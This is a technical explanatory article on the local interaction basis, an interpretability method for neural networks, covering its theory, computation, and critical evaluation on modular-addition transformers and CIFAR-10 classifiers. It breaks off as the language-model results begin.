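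The argument treats the weights that connect the modules as fixed, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much freedom those weights add. There might also be many more good non-modular solutions than modular ones. On whether trained networks are modular in practice, they cite Daniel Filan and others, who found in 2021 that image classifiers had more modular weights than comparable random networks. This is consistent with a preference for degenerate solutions but could have other causes. The logarithmic rule assumes that each connection removes a similar and independent amount of freedom, which Bushnaq and colleagues expect to be rare in practice.

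### From invariant to interpretable

The second premise, that degeneracy hides the computation, now has stronger support than it did in 2024. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and describes each by a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. It starts with small ReLU networks trained on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and adds neurons to build networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables. One method is to add a neuron with no outgoing weight, copy it and scale up the copies' activity. The copies don't affect the output but can dominate the table. The paper also proves that, for small sets of high-dimensional inputs such as images, a wide enough network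 can have a table whose correlation with any reference table is arbitrarily close to 1 or −1, whatever function the network computes. For ten such inputs, 44 extra neurons are enough.

This shows that raw activations can be misleading, but not that an invariant description will be readable. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that it will be, because removing degeneracy should leave fewer interactions between features. They prove that in a linear network, the interaction basis connects each feature to exactly one feature in the next layer. However, SVD can do the same for any single matrix, including a random one, so sparse connections in a linear layer are not evidence of meaningful parts.

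The eight-weight network from the beginning shows how this can go wrong. Suppose its only inputs are (3, 1) and (1, 3), equally often, with outputs (6, 2) and (4, 4). Because its last layer is linear, the features the interaction basis finds in the hidden layer are the principal components of the output, computed without subtracting the mean. These are roughly 0.87y₁ + 0.50y₂ and −0.50y₁ + 0.87y₂. The basis is invariant and perfectly sparse, because it mixes the output coordinates in the same way. But the sum and difference of the hidden units give y₁ and y₂, which would be easier to read for anyone who cared about the two outputs separately. The interaction basis contains the mixtures instead only because both outputs are always positive, so their product averages 14 rather than zero.

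Theiss and colleagues also show that requiring invariance can lead back to neurons, which are often polysemantic. In a network that uses tanh instead of ReLU and has no surplus neurons, the function-preserving changes they consider can rescale, copy or reorder the neurons' features and add others, but cannot remove any. The list of neurons in such a network is therefore already invariant up to scale and order.

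Bushnaq and colleagues could reply that exact symmetries are too narrow a test, since their definition of degeneracy also includes changes that preserve behaviour only approximately and only on the training data. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2026), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attribute a significant portion of networks' redundancy to exact symmetries, so some of it may have other sources. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports large families of approximately equivalent solutions even in networks whose structure has no such symmetries. A description that removed all of this freedom would be much more compact than a list of neurons, but it might not be easier to read.

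Theiss and colleagues restore a link between representation and function by choosing, among all the equivalent networks, those with the smallest sum of squared weights. Under certain conditions, these networks all have the same similarity table, at any width. Useless neurons drop out, and each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. But the result depends on the rule used to choose among equivalent networks. Their second rule, which penalises large activations instead of large incoming weights, generally gives the same features different relative weights. The interaction basis also depends on choices that invariance alone does not dictate, including the use of squared averages and of directions at right angles after rescaling.

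Averaging over all the data also risks treating rare but important features as degenerate. A feature of size 1 that appears on one input in 10,000 has a mean square of 0.0001, so at a noise scale of 0.001 it would count as degenerate, even if the network's output depends on it whenever it appears. L3D later avoided this kind of average by using a separate gradient for each input.

Rare features are also the ones packed most densely in superposition, but the interaction basis has at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that dropping their independence assumptions might require an overcomplete basis. A reader commenting on Apollo Research's summary of the two papers saw a deeper tension between singular learning theory, which suggests that a network uses fewer parameters than it has, and superposition, which suggests that its activations represent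 more features than they have dimensions. The reader noted that both can be true, but that the network's relationship to its data would then have to be quite special and perhaps fragile.

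## How the local interaction basis is computed

LIB converts each layer's activations into features with a single matrix. It computes this matrix from the layer's activations over a dataset and the derivatives of the next layer with respect to those activations.

The user first chooses which layers to include. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend layers close together, such as one after each attention and MLP block of a transformer, so that the result shows how the network is connected.

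### Centring and whitening the activations

Most networks add a constant, called a bias, to each unit's input. LIB turns these constants into weights by giving every layer an extra activation that always equals 1. A unit that computes ReLU(2h + 5) then has a weight of 2 on h and a weight of 5 on the extra activation. With this change, a layer returns zero whenever all its inputs, including the extra one, are zero.

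Bushnaq and colleagues write a layer's activations, with the 1 in front, as f. Subtracting each activation's mean is now a matrix multiplication, because it means subtracting the mean times the extra activation. They call this matrix H. The next step is PCA on the centred activations:

G = average over the inputs of (Hf)(Hf)ᵀ = UᵀDU.

The rows of U are the principal directions, and D is a diagonal matrix containing the variance along each direction. Multiplying Hf by U therefore gives the activations in the PCA basis. Neither this rotation nor the later one applies to the extra activation.

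The method then drops directions with almost no variance and divides each of the others by its standard deviation, so that all of them have variance 1. This is whitening, and the result is

f̃ = (D^(1/2))⁺ U H f.

The ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which for a diagonal matrix replaces each non-zero entry with its reciprocal and leaves zeros unchanged. By default, the code treats a component as zero only if it is below 10⁻¹⁵, so this step removes little more than directions that are constant up to rounding error. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 is kept, and whitening scales it up by a factor of 1,000. The next layer's derivative with respect to it shrinks by the same factor, so the direction still ranks low in the next step unless it strongly affects the next layer.

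### Rotating towards the next layer

The rest of the calculation runs backwards, from the last chosen layer to the first. The last layer has no successor, so its features are simply its centred activations in the PCA basis, without whitening. For every earlier layer, the method already has the features f̂ of the layer after it. It computes their Jacobian with respect to the whitened activations:

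J_ij(x) = ∂f̂_i(next layer) / ∂f̃_j.

Whitening gives these numbers a common unit, so each one approximates how much feature i in the next layer changes when the activation along direction j changes by one standard deviation.

The Jacobian usually differs from input to input, but the method needs a single set of directions for the whole dataset. It gets them by stacking the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall matrix and taking the right singular vectors. With 10,000 inputs and 60 features in each layer, this matrix has 600,000 rows and 60 columns. One can avoid storing it by computing the 60 × 60 matrix

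M_jk = average over x of Σ_i J_ij(x) J_ik(x)

and finding its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, M = VᵀΛV. The rows of V are the singular vectors, and the diagonal entries of Λ are the squared singular values, divided by the number of inputs. This resembles PCA on the rows of the Jacobians, except that nobody subtracts the mean. If the next layer had one feature and depended on this layer linearly, every row would be the same, and subtracting the mean would erase the whole effect.

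The method rotates the whitened activations with V, drops directions whose eigenvalues are close to zero, and multiplies each remaining direction by the square root of its eigenvalue. Altogether,

f̂ = Cf, with C = Λ^(1/2) V (D^(1/2))⁺ U H.

The matrices act from right to left:

| Matrix | Contents | Effect on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| H | Means of the activations | Centres them |
| U | Principal directions | Rotates them to the PCA basis |
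| (D^(1/2))⁺ | One over each standard deviation, or zero | Drops constant directions and whitens the rest |
| V | Eigenvectors of M | Rotates them to the directions that affect the next layer most |
| Λ^(1/2) | Square roots of the eigenvalues of M | Drops directions without effect and scales the rest by importance |

One equation in the paper's appendix reverses the order of V and Λ^(1/2). That would scale the directions before rotating them, although the entries of Λ belong to the rotated directions. The paper's pseudocode uses the order given here.

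Multiplying by Λ^(1/2) makes each feature's variance equal to its eigenvalue, so the features that vary most are also the ones that affect the next layer most. It also passes information backwards, because a feature with little influence on later layers is now small, so its derivatives are small and it contributes little to M one layer earlier. If a direction affects only features that the method has dropped, its eigenvalue is zero and the method drops it too.

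### An example with three activations

Suppose a layer has three uncorrelated activations with mean zero and variances 16, 4 and 1. The next layer is the last, and its two outputs are

g₁ = 3(f₂/2 + f₃)/√2

g₂ = (f₂/2 − f₃)/√2.

PCA does not change the axes here, and it ranks f₁ first, with 16/21 (76 per cent) of the variance, even though neither output depends on f₁. Each of the other two activations affects both outputs, so there are four connections.

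Whitening gives f̃₁ = f₁/4, f̃₂ = f₂/2 and f̃₃ = f₃. In these coordinates the outputs are 3(f̃₂ + f̃₃)/√2 and (f̃₂ − f̃₃)/√2. They are uncorrelated, so they are already in their own PCA basis and the method can use them as they stand. The Jacobian is the same for every input, with rows (0, 3/√2, 3/√2) and (0, 1/√2, −1/√2), and M has the rows

(0, 0, 0), (0, 5, 4) and (0, 4, 5).

Its eigenvalues are 9, 1 and 0. The eigenvector for 9 is the direction (f̃₂ + f̃₃)/√2, the one for 1 is (f̃₂ − f̃₃)/√2, and the one for 0 is f̃₁. LIB therefore drops f₁, the activation that PCA ranked first. After scaling by √9 = 3 and √1 = 1, the two remaining features are

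f̂₁ = 3(f₂/2 + f₃)/√2 and f̂₂ = (f₂/2 − f₃)/√2,

which are exactly g₁ and g₂. Each feature now affects one output, and the four connections have become two.

Whitening makes the directions that matter in this layer correspond one to one with the principal components of the next layer. Without it, the singular vectors of the Jacobian with respect to the original f₂ and f₃ point roughly along (0.40, 0.92) and (0.92, −0.40), and each affects both outputs.

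For any linear layer, the LIB features are the layer's centred outputs in their PCA basis, as Bushnaq and colleagues prove in the companion paper. Let W′ be the weights that act on the whitened activations f̃, with the SVD W′ = PSQᵀ. Whitened activations have the identity as their covariance matrix, so the covariance of the outputs is W′W′ᵀ = PS²Pᵀ and the columns of P are their principal directions. In that basis the outputs are PᵀW′f̃ = SQᵀf̃. Their Jacobian is SQᵀ, so M = QS²Qᵀ and the LIB features are also SQᵀf̃. In a network made only of linear layers, the features in every layer are therefore the network's centred outputs in their PCA basis.

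### Why the basis may not be the sparsest

There is no such proof for real networks, which are not linear. The singular vectors of the Jacobian always give the sparsest interactions for a single input, but different inputs have different Jacobians, and singular vectors that suit one may not suit another. Bushnaq and colleagues call the stacked SVD a guess at the best basis for a whole dataset, modelled on a procedure for applying SVD to tables with more than two dimensions. They say in a footnote that they have not proven that the stacked SVD always gives the sparsest interactions.

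A small example shows that it doesn't. Let f̃₁ and f̃₂ be independent, with variance 1 and distributions symmetric around zero, and let the outputs be

y₁ = |f̃₁| and y₂ = f̃₁ + f̃₂.

Two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute value, as ReLU(f̃₁) + ReLU(−f̃₁). The outputs are uncorrelated, so PCA only subtracts their mean. The derivatives of y₁ are (1, 0) or (−1, 0), depending on the sign of f̃₁, and those of y₂ are (1, 1). M then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its eigenvectors are roughly (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, −0.85). Both directions affect both outputs, which makes four connections. The whitened activations the method started from had only three, because f̃₂ does not affect y₁.

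Using f̃₁ and f̃₁ + f̃₂ as the features would leave only two connections. LIB cannot find that pair because it considers only directions at right angles to each other after whitening.

### Measuring interactions with integrated gradients

The basis says nothing yet about how strongly any two features interact. Bushnaq and colleagues measure this with integrated gradients, a method that Eric Friedman developed in 2004 for sharing costs in economics and that Mukund Sundararajan and others brought to neural networks in 2017. Let F be the function that computes the next layer's features from this layer's. For an input x, the share of feature i in the next layer that one should attribute to feature j in this layer is

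A_ij(x) = f̂_j(x) · ∫₀¹ (∂F_i/∂z_j evaluated at z = αf̂(x)) dα.

The integral averages the derivative along a straight line from zero to the actual activations.

Using only the derivative at the end of the line can give the wrong total. Suppose F multiplies two features whose values are 3 and 2. The derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other, so derivative times value is 6 for each. These add up to 12, but the output is 6. Along the line, both derivatives grow steadily from zero and average half their final size, so integrated gradients attribute 3 to each feature, which adds up to the correct total of 6.

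If ReLUs are the only nonlinearity between the two layers, the integral is unnecessary. Scaling all the inputs, including the extra activation that carries the biases, by a positive number never switches a ReLU on or off, so the derivative is the same along the whole line. The language models that Bushnaq and colleagues studied use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Skipping the integral is only approximately correct for GELU, but they judged the approximation good enough to use.

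Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that accompanies the two papers, defends the choice of integrated gradients with five axioms:

- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- The attributions for a feature add up to its value.
- A feature gets no share of anything that does not depend on it.
- The attributions for a weighted sum are the weighted sum of the attributions.
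- If one rotates the coordinates so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis gets the whole attribution.

According to the post, Friedman showed that the first four axioms permit only averages over paths from the baseline, here zero, to the activation vector. Only the straight path also satisfies the fifth axiom. On any other path, the activations leave the line through zero and the activation vector, so directions in which the input has no activation can receive some of the attribution.

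*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found problems with earlier claims about the uniqueness of integrated gradients. It repaired those claims by adding an axiom that no input gets a negative share if the output never falls on the way from the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gave four alternative sets of axioms.

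A reader of Apollo Research's post questioned the axioms themselves, seeing no reason why attributions should add up to the feature's value, or why the derivative at zero should matter for a network whose activations are somewhere else. Another commenter replied that without some such bound, the numbers would hardly be attributions. The researchers also had no principled way to choose the baseline. A baseline of zero switches off the biases too. The mean activations are a natural alternative, but putting the mean of one layer through the network usually does not give the mean of the next, so the shares would no longer add up.

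A more practical argument for integrated gradients is that they take less compute. Measuring every interaction between two layers of 768 features by removing the interactions one at a time would require running the network 768², or about 590,000, times per input. Integrated gradients need 768 backward passes for each point on the line.

### From attributions to an interaction graph

The attributions so far belong to single inputs. For a single input, the question of which direction mattered has a trivial answer, namely the direction of the activation vector itself, and every input would get its own feature. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore combine the attributions over the dataset as a root mean square:

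E_ij = √(average over x of A_ij(x)²).

Squaring prevents an attribution of 2 on one input from cancelling an attribution of −2 on another, but the averages no longer obey the second axiom. A strong but rare interaction also comes out weak, as rare features do in the interaction basis. Apollo Research had tried a more elaborate definition, which attributed the size of a feature over the whole dataset at once, but dropped it after finding counterexamples. In the code library, *rib (LIB)*, the developers describe the current combination of basis and edges as the "most up-to-date and possibly correct version".

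These numbers are the edges of the interaction graph, which connects every LIB feature to every feature in the next layer. In the example with three activations, the edges from f₂ and f₃ to g₁ both have size 2.12, and those to g₂ have size 0.71. In the LIB there is instead one edge of size 3 and one of size 1.

The scaling by Λ^(1/2) affects the sizes of a feature's incoming edges but not its outgoing edges. Doubling a feature doubles its incoming edges. It also halves the derivatives of the next layer with respect to that feature, which offsets the doubling and leaves the outgoing edges the same. An edge is therefore large if it carries a strong influence to a feature that matters to later layers.

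### Removing edges and finding modules

Bushnaq and colleagues ablate these edges to check how many the network needs. To remove the edge from feature j to feature i, they run the step between the layers twice, once normally and once with feature j set to zero, which is its mean because the features are centred. They take feature i from the second run and all the other features from the first, then run the rest of the network on the combined features. If they remove many edges at once, each feature in the next layer may need its own run, with its own set of inputs at zero.

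Bushnaq and colleagues remove the smallest edges first and use a bisection search to find how many they can remove while keeping performance at a chosen level. The search halves the range of possible numbers each round and typically takes 10 to 20 rounds. It assumes that performance gets steadily worse as more edges are removed. Removing edges can also produce combinations of activations that never occur when the network runs normally. The researchers acknowledge this risk, which is common in ablation methods, and say that the technique seems to work in practice.

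The last step is to look for modules in the graph. What they would like to know is how many features one would have to delete to disconnect two groups completely. That number is too expensive to compute, so they use the Leiden algorithm, a fast method for finding communities in large graphs. They first replace each edge by

𝓔_ij = log(E_ij/ε),

where ε is the smallest edge that the network needs to stay accurate, according to the ablations. The logarithm comes from the theory paper's rule for the cost of connections between modules. It flattens the differences, so that an edge 1,000 times as large as ε counts only three times as much as an edge ten times as large.

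The algorithm then assigns each feature to a module so as to maximise

Q = (1/2m) Σ (𝓔_ij − k_i k_j/2m), summed over pairs of features in adjacent layers that belong to the same module.

Here k_i is the total weight of the edges to feature i from the layer below, k_j is the total weight of the edges from feature j to the layer above, and m is the total weight of all edges. The term k_i k_j/2m is the expected weight between the two features if edges were placed without regard to modules. A grouping scores well if the edges between its members are heavier than expected. Because Q is based on edges and the original aim concerned features, Bushnaq and colleagues describe the modularity analysis as a proof of concept.

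### Changes for transformers

LIB requires each layer's activations to be a function of the previous layer's. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses the attention and MLP blocks, so information can skip a layer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore rewrite the network so that every layer takes the stream as part of its input and passes it on as part of its output. They concatenate parallel activations into a single vector. The rewrite doesn't change the function the network computes.

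Layer normalisation, which many transformers apply before each block, divides the activations by their standard deviation for the current token. Every activation affects the standard deviation, which in turn affects every result, so the graph would have an edge between every pair of features. To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues split the operation into two layers. One computes the variance and adds it to the stream as a separate feature, which LIB leaves unchanged, and the other does the division. With 768 features, this replaces about 590,000 edges with 768 into the variance, 768 out of it, and those that carry each feature forward. A transformer block then has six sets of edges, four of them from its two layer normalisations.

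The remaining problem is the number of tokens. Attention lets a feature at one position affect features at later positions, so the Jacobian has an entry for every pair of features and every pair of positions. With 1,024 tokens and 768 features per layer, that is about 600 billion entries.

Computing M requires only sums of products of the entries, which random signs can estimate with little computation. For example, 3² + 4² = 25 can be estimated by giving 3 and 4 random signs, adding them and squaring the total. The result is 49 if the signs agree and 1 if they differ, and these average to 25. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly multiply a next-layer feature at each position by a random sign, add up the positions and take the gradient of the total. This takes one backward pass per feature instead of one per feature and position.

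They use a single random draw of signs per text. For the M of an MLP layer the result is exact, because MLPs treat each position separately and so there are no cross terms between positions to cancel. For attention layers they found the error small compared with the error from using a limited dataset. A second draw on the same text would also take as much compute as a draw on a new text, and the new text is always more informative. They tried random signs for the sum over features too, but the errors were large, so they compute that sum in full.

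The Jacobians require the most computation. For GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues ran PCA on 51 million tokens but collected Jacobians on only 512,000, which took about 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

Methods based on derivatives may also miss interactions in attention, which uses a softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. If one score is far above the others, the softmax is saturated and small changes to the scores barely affect the weights, though a large change could redirect the attention entirely. A reader of Apollo Research's summary wondered whether LIB was missing interactions for this reason. Another commenter doubted it, reporting that gradients taken along a whole path from a baseline had given qualitatively similar results.

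### Using gradients to the final layer

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested the global interaction basis, which is closer to the version in the theory paper. It differs from LIB only in M. Instead of the Jacobian to the next layer's features, it uses the Jacobian to those of the final layer:

M_jk = average over x of Σ_i (∂f̂_i(final layer)/∂f̃_j) (∂f̂_i(final layer)/∂f̃_k).

LIB and the global version can drop different directions. Suppose a direction affects a feature in the next layer on only half of the inputs, and that feature affects the output only on the other half. The direction then never influences the output, so the global version drops it. LIB averages over the inputs one layer at a time, so it finds an effect at both steps and keeps the direction.

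The global and local bases differed little in practice. In the global basis, one transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 needed 131 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP layer to keep 99.9 per cent accuracy. In the LIB, it needed 133 and 82. The two graphs had very similar features, and neither was clearly easier to interpret. The two bases also gave similar results on a small language model, so Bushnaq and colleagues concentrated on the local version, which takes less computation.

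## The local interaction basis on modular addition and CIFAR-10

Bushnaq and colleagues first tried LIB on a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 and a small image classifier with two hidden layers. They trained five of each with different random seeds and compared LIB with the PCA basis, which they call a minimal baseline. Other researchers had already worked out how transformers add modulo 113, so LIB's features for that task can be checked against a known answer.

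### Addition on a clock

Adding modulo 113 means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The transformer takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and predicts the answer at the equals sign. It has one layer with four attention heads, an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons, a residual stream of 128 activations and no layer normalisation.

There are 113² = 12,769 possible questions. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each network on 30 per cent of them, computed the LIB and PCA bases on the same 30 per cent, and tested on the rest. The test loss fell sharply about a third of the way through 60,000 passes over the data, and all five networks ended with 100 per cent accuracy.

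The design follows that of Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, who reverse-engineered such a network. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a clock, where the hour after 12 is 1 and not 13. The algorithm has four steps:

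1. The embedding turns each number x into cos(ωx) and sin(ωx), where ω = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using identities such as cos(ω(x + y)) = cos(ωx)cos(ωy) − sin(ωx)sin(ωy).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(ω(x + y − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
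4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 and the angle is 112/113 of a full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out. Both frequencies are among the five that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a range of three to eight frequencies across their networks.

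Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. The weights from the MLP neurons to the outputs consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. A good basis for such a network should therefore have about ten important features in the 128-dimensional residual stream, which fits LIB's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The embedding also contained a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly used, which LIB should rank low or drop.

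Later work changed one detail of this account. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that add modulo 59 and found that the neurons in the first MLP layer receive sums such as cos(ωx) + cos(ωy), not the cosine of x + y. This was true even of a network that other researchers had published as an example of the clock algorithm. For each frequency, attention seems to add the two points on the circle as vectors, so the MLP has to compute the angle.

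### Irrelevant features and mixed frequencies

To look for features that the network does not use, Bushnaq and colleagues inspected the first 25 features between the attention and MLP layers of each network. They counted those with incoming edges in the interaction graph but no outgoing ones. They report 3 such features in the LIB and around 14 in the PCA basis, although they list 15 for the latter.

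Bushnaq and colleagues also labelled features by frequency. Any activation in this network is a sum of waves in x and y, and each wave explains a share of its variance. A feature that gets 70 per cent of its variance from cos(7x + 7y) and 30 per cent from cos(31x + 31y), for instance, mixes two frequencies. In each of three layers, they counted how many of the top ten features had more than 90 per cent of their variance explained by one wave.

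| Seed | Irrelevant features, LIB | Irrelevant features, PCA | Single-wave features, LIB | Single-wave features, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 15 | 74 | 68 |

LIB had fewer irrelevant features in every network, but Bushnaq and colleagues call the count rough and expect some false positives. The comparison also favours LIB because it should rank useless features below the first 25. The first 15 features in both bases all appeared to be in use, so someone who read only those would have gained little from LIB.

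The difference was larger just before the output weights, where PCA had many irrelevant features and LIB did not. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as a somewhat trivial failure of PCA, since one could run PCA after the output weights instead. They find the middle layer more interesting because it has no such fix. They think the residual stream carries leftover information that later layers ignore.

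LIB's lead in single-wave features comes entirely from the seed 4 network. In the other four networks, LIB had 61 such features and PCA had 63, and Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that LIB has no consistent advantage. They do not explain the difference in seed 4, which arose in the embedding layer. Two frequencies may have had the same variance there, in which case PCA cannot separate them and may return mixtures of both.

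The measure may also reject some good features. The results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that the middle layer contains sums like cos(ωx) + cos(ωy). Such a feature has one frequency but two waves, each explaining 50 per cent of the variance, so it fails the test. This affects both bases and does not obviously favour either, but the totals may be too low.

A bigger limitation is that the labels depend on knowing which waves to look for. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes networks that multiply modulo 113. These networks seemed to need all frequencies at once when analysed with the waves that suit addition, and earlier results suggested an algorithm that was harder to interpret. But discrete logarithms turn multiplication into addition. With waves defined on the logarithms, the embedding was sparse and the neurons fell into clean groups by frequency. Someone using the wrong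 waves could therefore give a good basis a poor score.

### Edges and modules in the addition networks

Bushnaq and colleagues next removed the weakest edges from each graph while accuracy stayed above 99.9 per cent. Across the attention layer, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in all five networks, but across the MLP it needed fewer in three and more in two. They treat the attention result as tentative evidence for LIB. That seems right, because if either basis were equally likely to need fewer edges, LIB would still need fewer in all five networks about one time in 32. LIB also tended to need slightly fewer features, but this depended heavily on the seed.

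The known algorithm gives a rough idea of how sparse the graph could be. Suppose each frequency has two features per layer, and these affect only the two features of the same frequency in the next layer. That makes four edges per frequency, or 32 for a network with eight frequencies. For seed 0, LIB's graph has 133 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP. Both counts are far below the 16,384 possible edges between two layers of 128 features each, but well above 32. Some of the extra edges may be real, since the attention weights in these networks also vary with the inputs.

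If the clustering worked perfectly, each frequency would have its own module. Bushnaq and colleagues show one network where the modules mostly separated the three main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36, and say they cherry-picked it as the simplest of the five. They also lowered the algorithm's resolution parameter from its default of 1 to 0.5. This parameter multiplies the expected weight between features in the modularity score, so a lower value favours larger modules. The modules were less clear in the other networks, and they conclude that the method is not reliable. They could judge the tuned setting because they knew that the frequencies ought to separate, but this check would not be available for a network whose algorithm is unknown.

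### A small image classifier

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. The networks that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 pass these numbers through two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons.

The CIFAR-10 networks classified between 46.6 and 48.4 per cent of the test images correctly. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and logistic regression on the pixels, which has no hidden layers, gives 41 per cent. *How far can we go without convolution* (Lin, Memisevic and Konda, 2015) reached about 70 per cent with fully connected networks by adding linear bottleneck layers and a stage of training without labels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* reports 82 per cent for a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Bushnaq and colleagues expected their networks to rely on simple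 cues such as hue and brightness rather than on shapes.

On CIFAR-10, LIB was sparser than PCA in every layer of all five networks. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove all but about 25 edges between each pair of layers while keeping accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The two hidden layers could have up to 3,600 edges between them, so more than 99 per cent of the possible interactions there were not needed.

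This is LIB's clearest success on either task, but the networks may have been unusually easy for it. They scored only six or seven points higher than a linear classifier, so much of what they compute may be close to linear. LIB is guaranteed to find one-to-one connections in a linear network.

### The animal-versus-vehicle direction

In the LIB graph for one of these networks, a path of thick edges ran from the input to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that all the features along it helped distinguish animals from vehicles. The paper describes CIFAR-10 as having five classes of each, but Krizhevsky lists six animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship and truck).

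They measured how well a score separates the two groups by its AUROC, the probability that a random image from one group scores higher than a random image from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Adding up the network's output probabilities within each group gave an AUROC of 0.946 and identified the correct group for 88.2 per cent of images, compared with 60 per cent for always answering "animal". A single LIB direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932, nearly as high as the whole network's.

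In every layer, including the raw pixels, LIB found a single direction that separates animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several directions. The two bases are identical in the output layer, so LIB's advantage must come from earlier layers. The most likely reason is that LIB works backwards from the outputs. If one principal component of the outputs separates animals from vehicles, LIB searches each earlier layer for the directions that produce it, while PCA does nothing to keep the distinction in a single direction.

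### Supplying the true label

The animal or vehicle label explained only 54 per cent of the variance along this direction. To test whether the rest was noise or a sign that the feature had a second function, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the feature's value on each image with its average for the correct group. An animal image got the animal average, even if the network had classified it as a vehicle. Accuracy across the ten classes rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent, which they took as evidence that they had interpreted the feature correctly.

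The intervention gives the network part of the answer, because choosing the average requires the true label. The higher accuracy is therefore not an improvement that anyone could use on unlabelled images. Some increase is to be expected, and a rough calculation indicates how much. An image in the right class is almost always in the right group too, so the network names the right class for about 47.6/88.2, or 54 per cent, of the images it puts in the right group. If it always had the right group and did equally well on the remaining images, its overall accuracy would also be about 54 per cent. The measured 54.6 per cent is close to this, so changing a single direction seems to have given the network nearly the full benefit of knowing the group. (The estimate is probably a little high for the images it had put in the wrong group, which are likely to be harder.)

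This is good evidence that the direction affects the output in the way its name suggests. If the network did not use the direction, changing it would have made no difference. Supplying true labels does not always help. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes image classifiers that first predict concepts chosen by people and then use them to predict the class. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones usually raised accuracy, but it slightly increased the error in one network whose internal concepts matched the true ones less well.

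It is harder to tell whether the remaining 46 per cent of the variance was noise. The intervention removed that variation and corrected the group at the same time, so the benefit of the correction could hide some loss of useful information. Using the average for the group the network predicts, instead of the true group, would separate these effects. If accuracy stayed at 47.6 per cent, the network would not need the variation. Bushnaq and colleagues do not report this test.

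They do not report the effect of wrong labels either. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) intervenes on concept-based classifiers with both correct and incorrect concept values. When the prediction depended more on the concepts, correct values helped more and incorrect values did more harm. The harm counted against the possibility that the gains came simply from the more responsive classifier having more capacity. For LIB, similar harm from wrong labels would have confirmed that the direction can push the network towards either group.

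The intervention also doesn't show that LIB is needed to find the direction. One could test this by intervening on the best PCA direction, or on the difference between the average activations for animals and for vehicles, and comparing the gains. Bushnaq and colleagues also don't specify the layer in which they intervened. If it was the output layer, the intervention would only raise or lower the scores of the ten classes, and we would learn nothing from it about how the hidden layers work.

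### LIB's results on the four tests

LIB did best at finding features that affect the output. In the modular addition networks, fewer of its top-ranked features were irrelevant, and in the CIFAR-10 network it found a direction with a large effect on accuracy. It also passed the sparsity test on CIFAR-10, but on modular addition it passed only across the attention layer because the MLP results depended on the seed.

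The local interaction basis (LIB) did not pass the interpretability test on modular addition, where the test was most objective because the algorithm is known. On CIFAR-10, LIB isolated one meaningful feature better than PCA did, which is encouraging but is little evidence about the other features. Only the label intervention tested a prediction. Its result was in the expected direction and of a plausible size, so LIB partly passed. But the intervention included no wrong labels and no comparison with PCA, which makes it a weak test of the method itself.

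The published summaries are more favourable than these results. The paper's conclusion describes LIB's representations of the small networks as more interpretable than PCA's, but its results section describes the features on modular addition as about equally interpretable. On Apollo Research's website, Bushnaq and colleagues write that the basis for the small networks "contains only computationally-relevant features", although they had counted three features that appeared irrelevant.

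## The local interaction basis on language models, and why it failed

LIB's successes on small networks did not carry over to language models. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small and on TinyStories-1M, a model with a million parameters that Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained on short children's stories. They computed the basis for GPT-2 from web text and the basis for TinyStories-1M from the stories, and they had far more Jacobian data for the smaller model:

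| | GPT-2 small | TinyStories-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 8 |
| Activations in the residual stream | 768 | 64 |
| Texts used for Jacobians | 500 | 50,000 |
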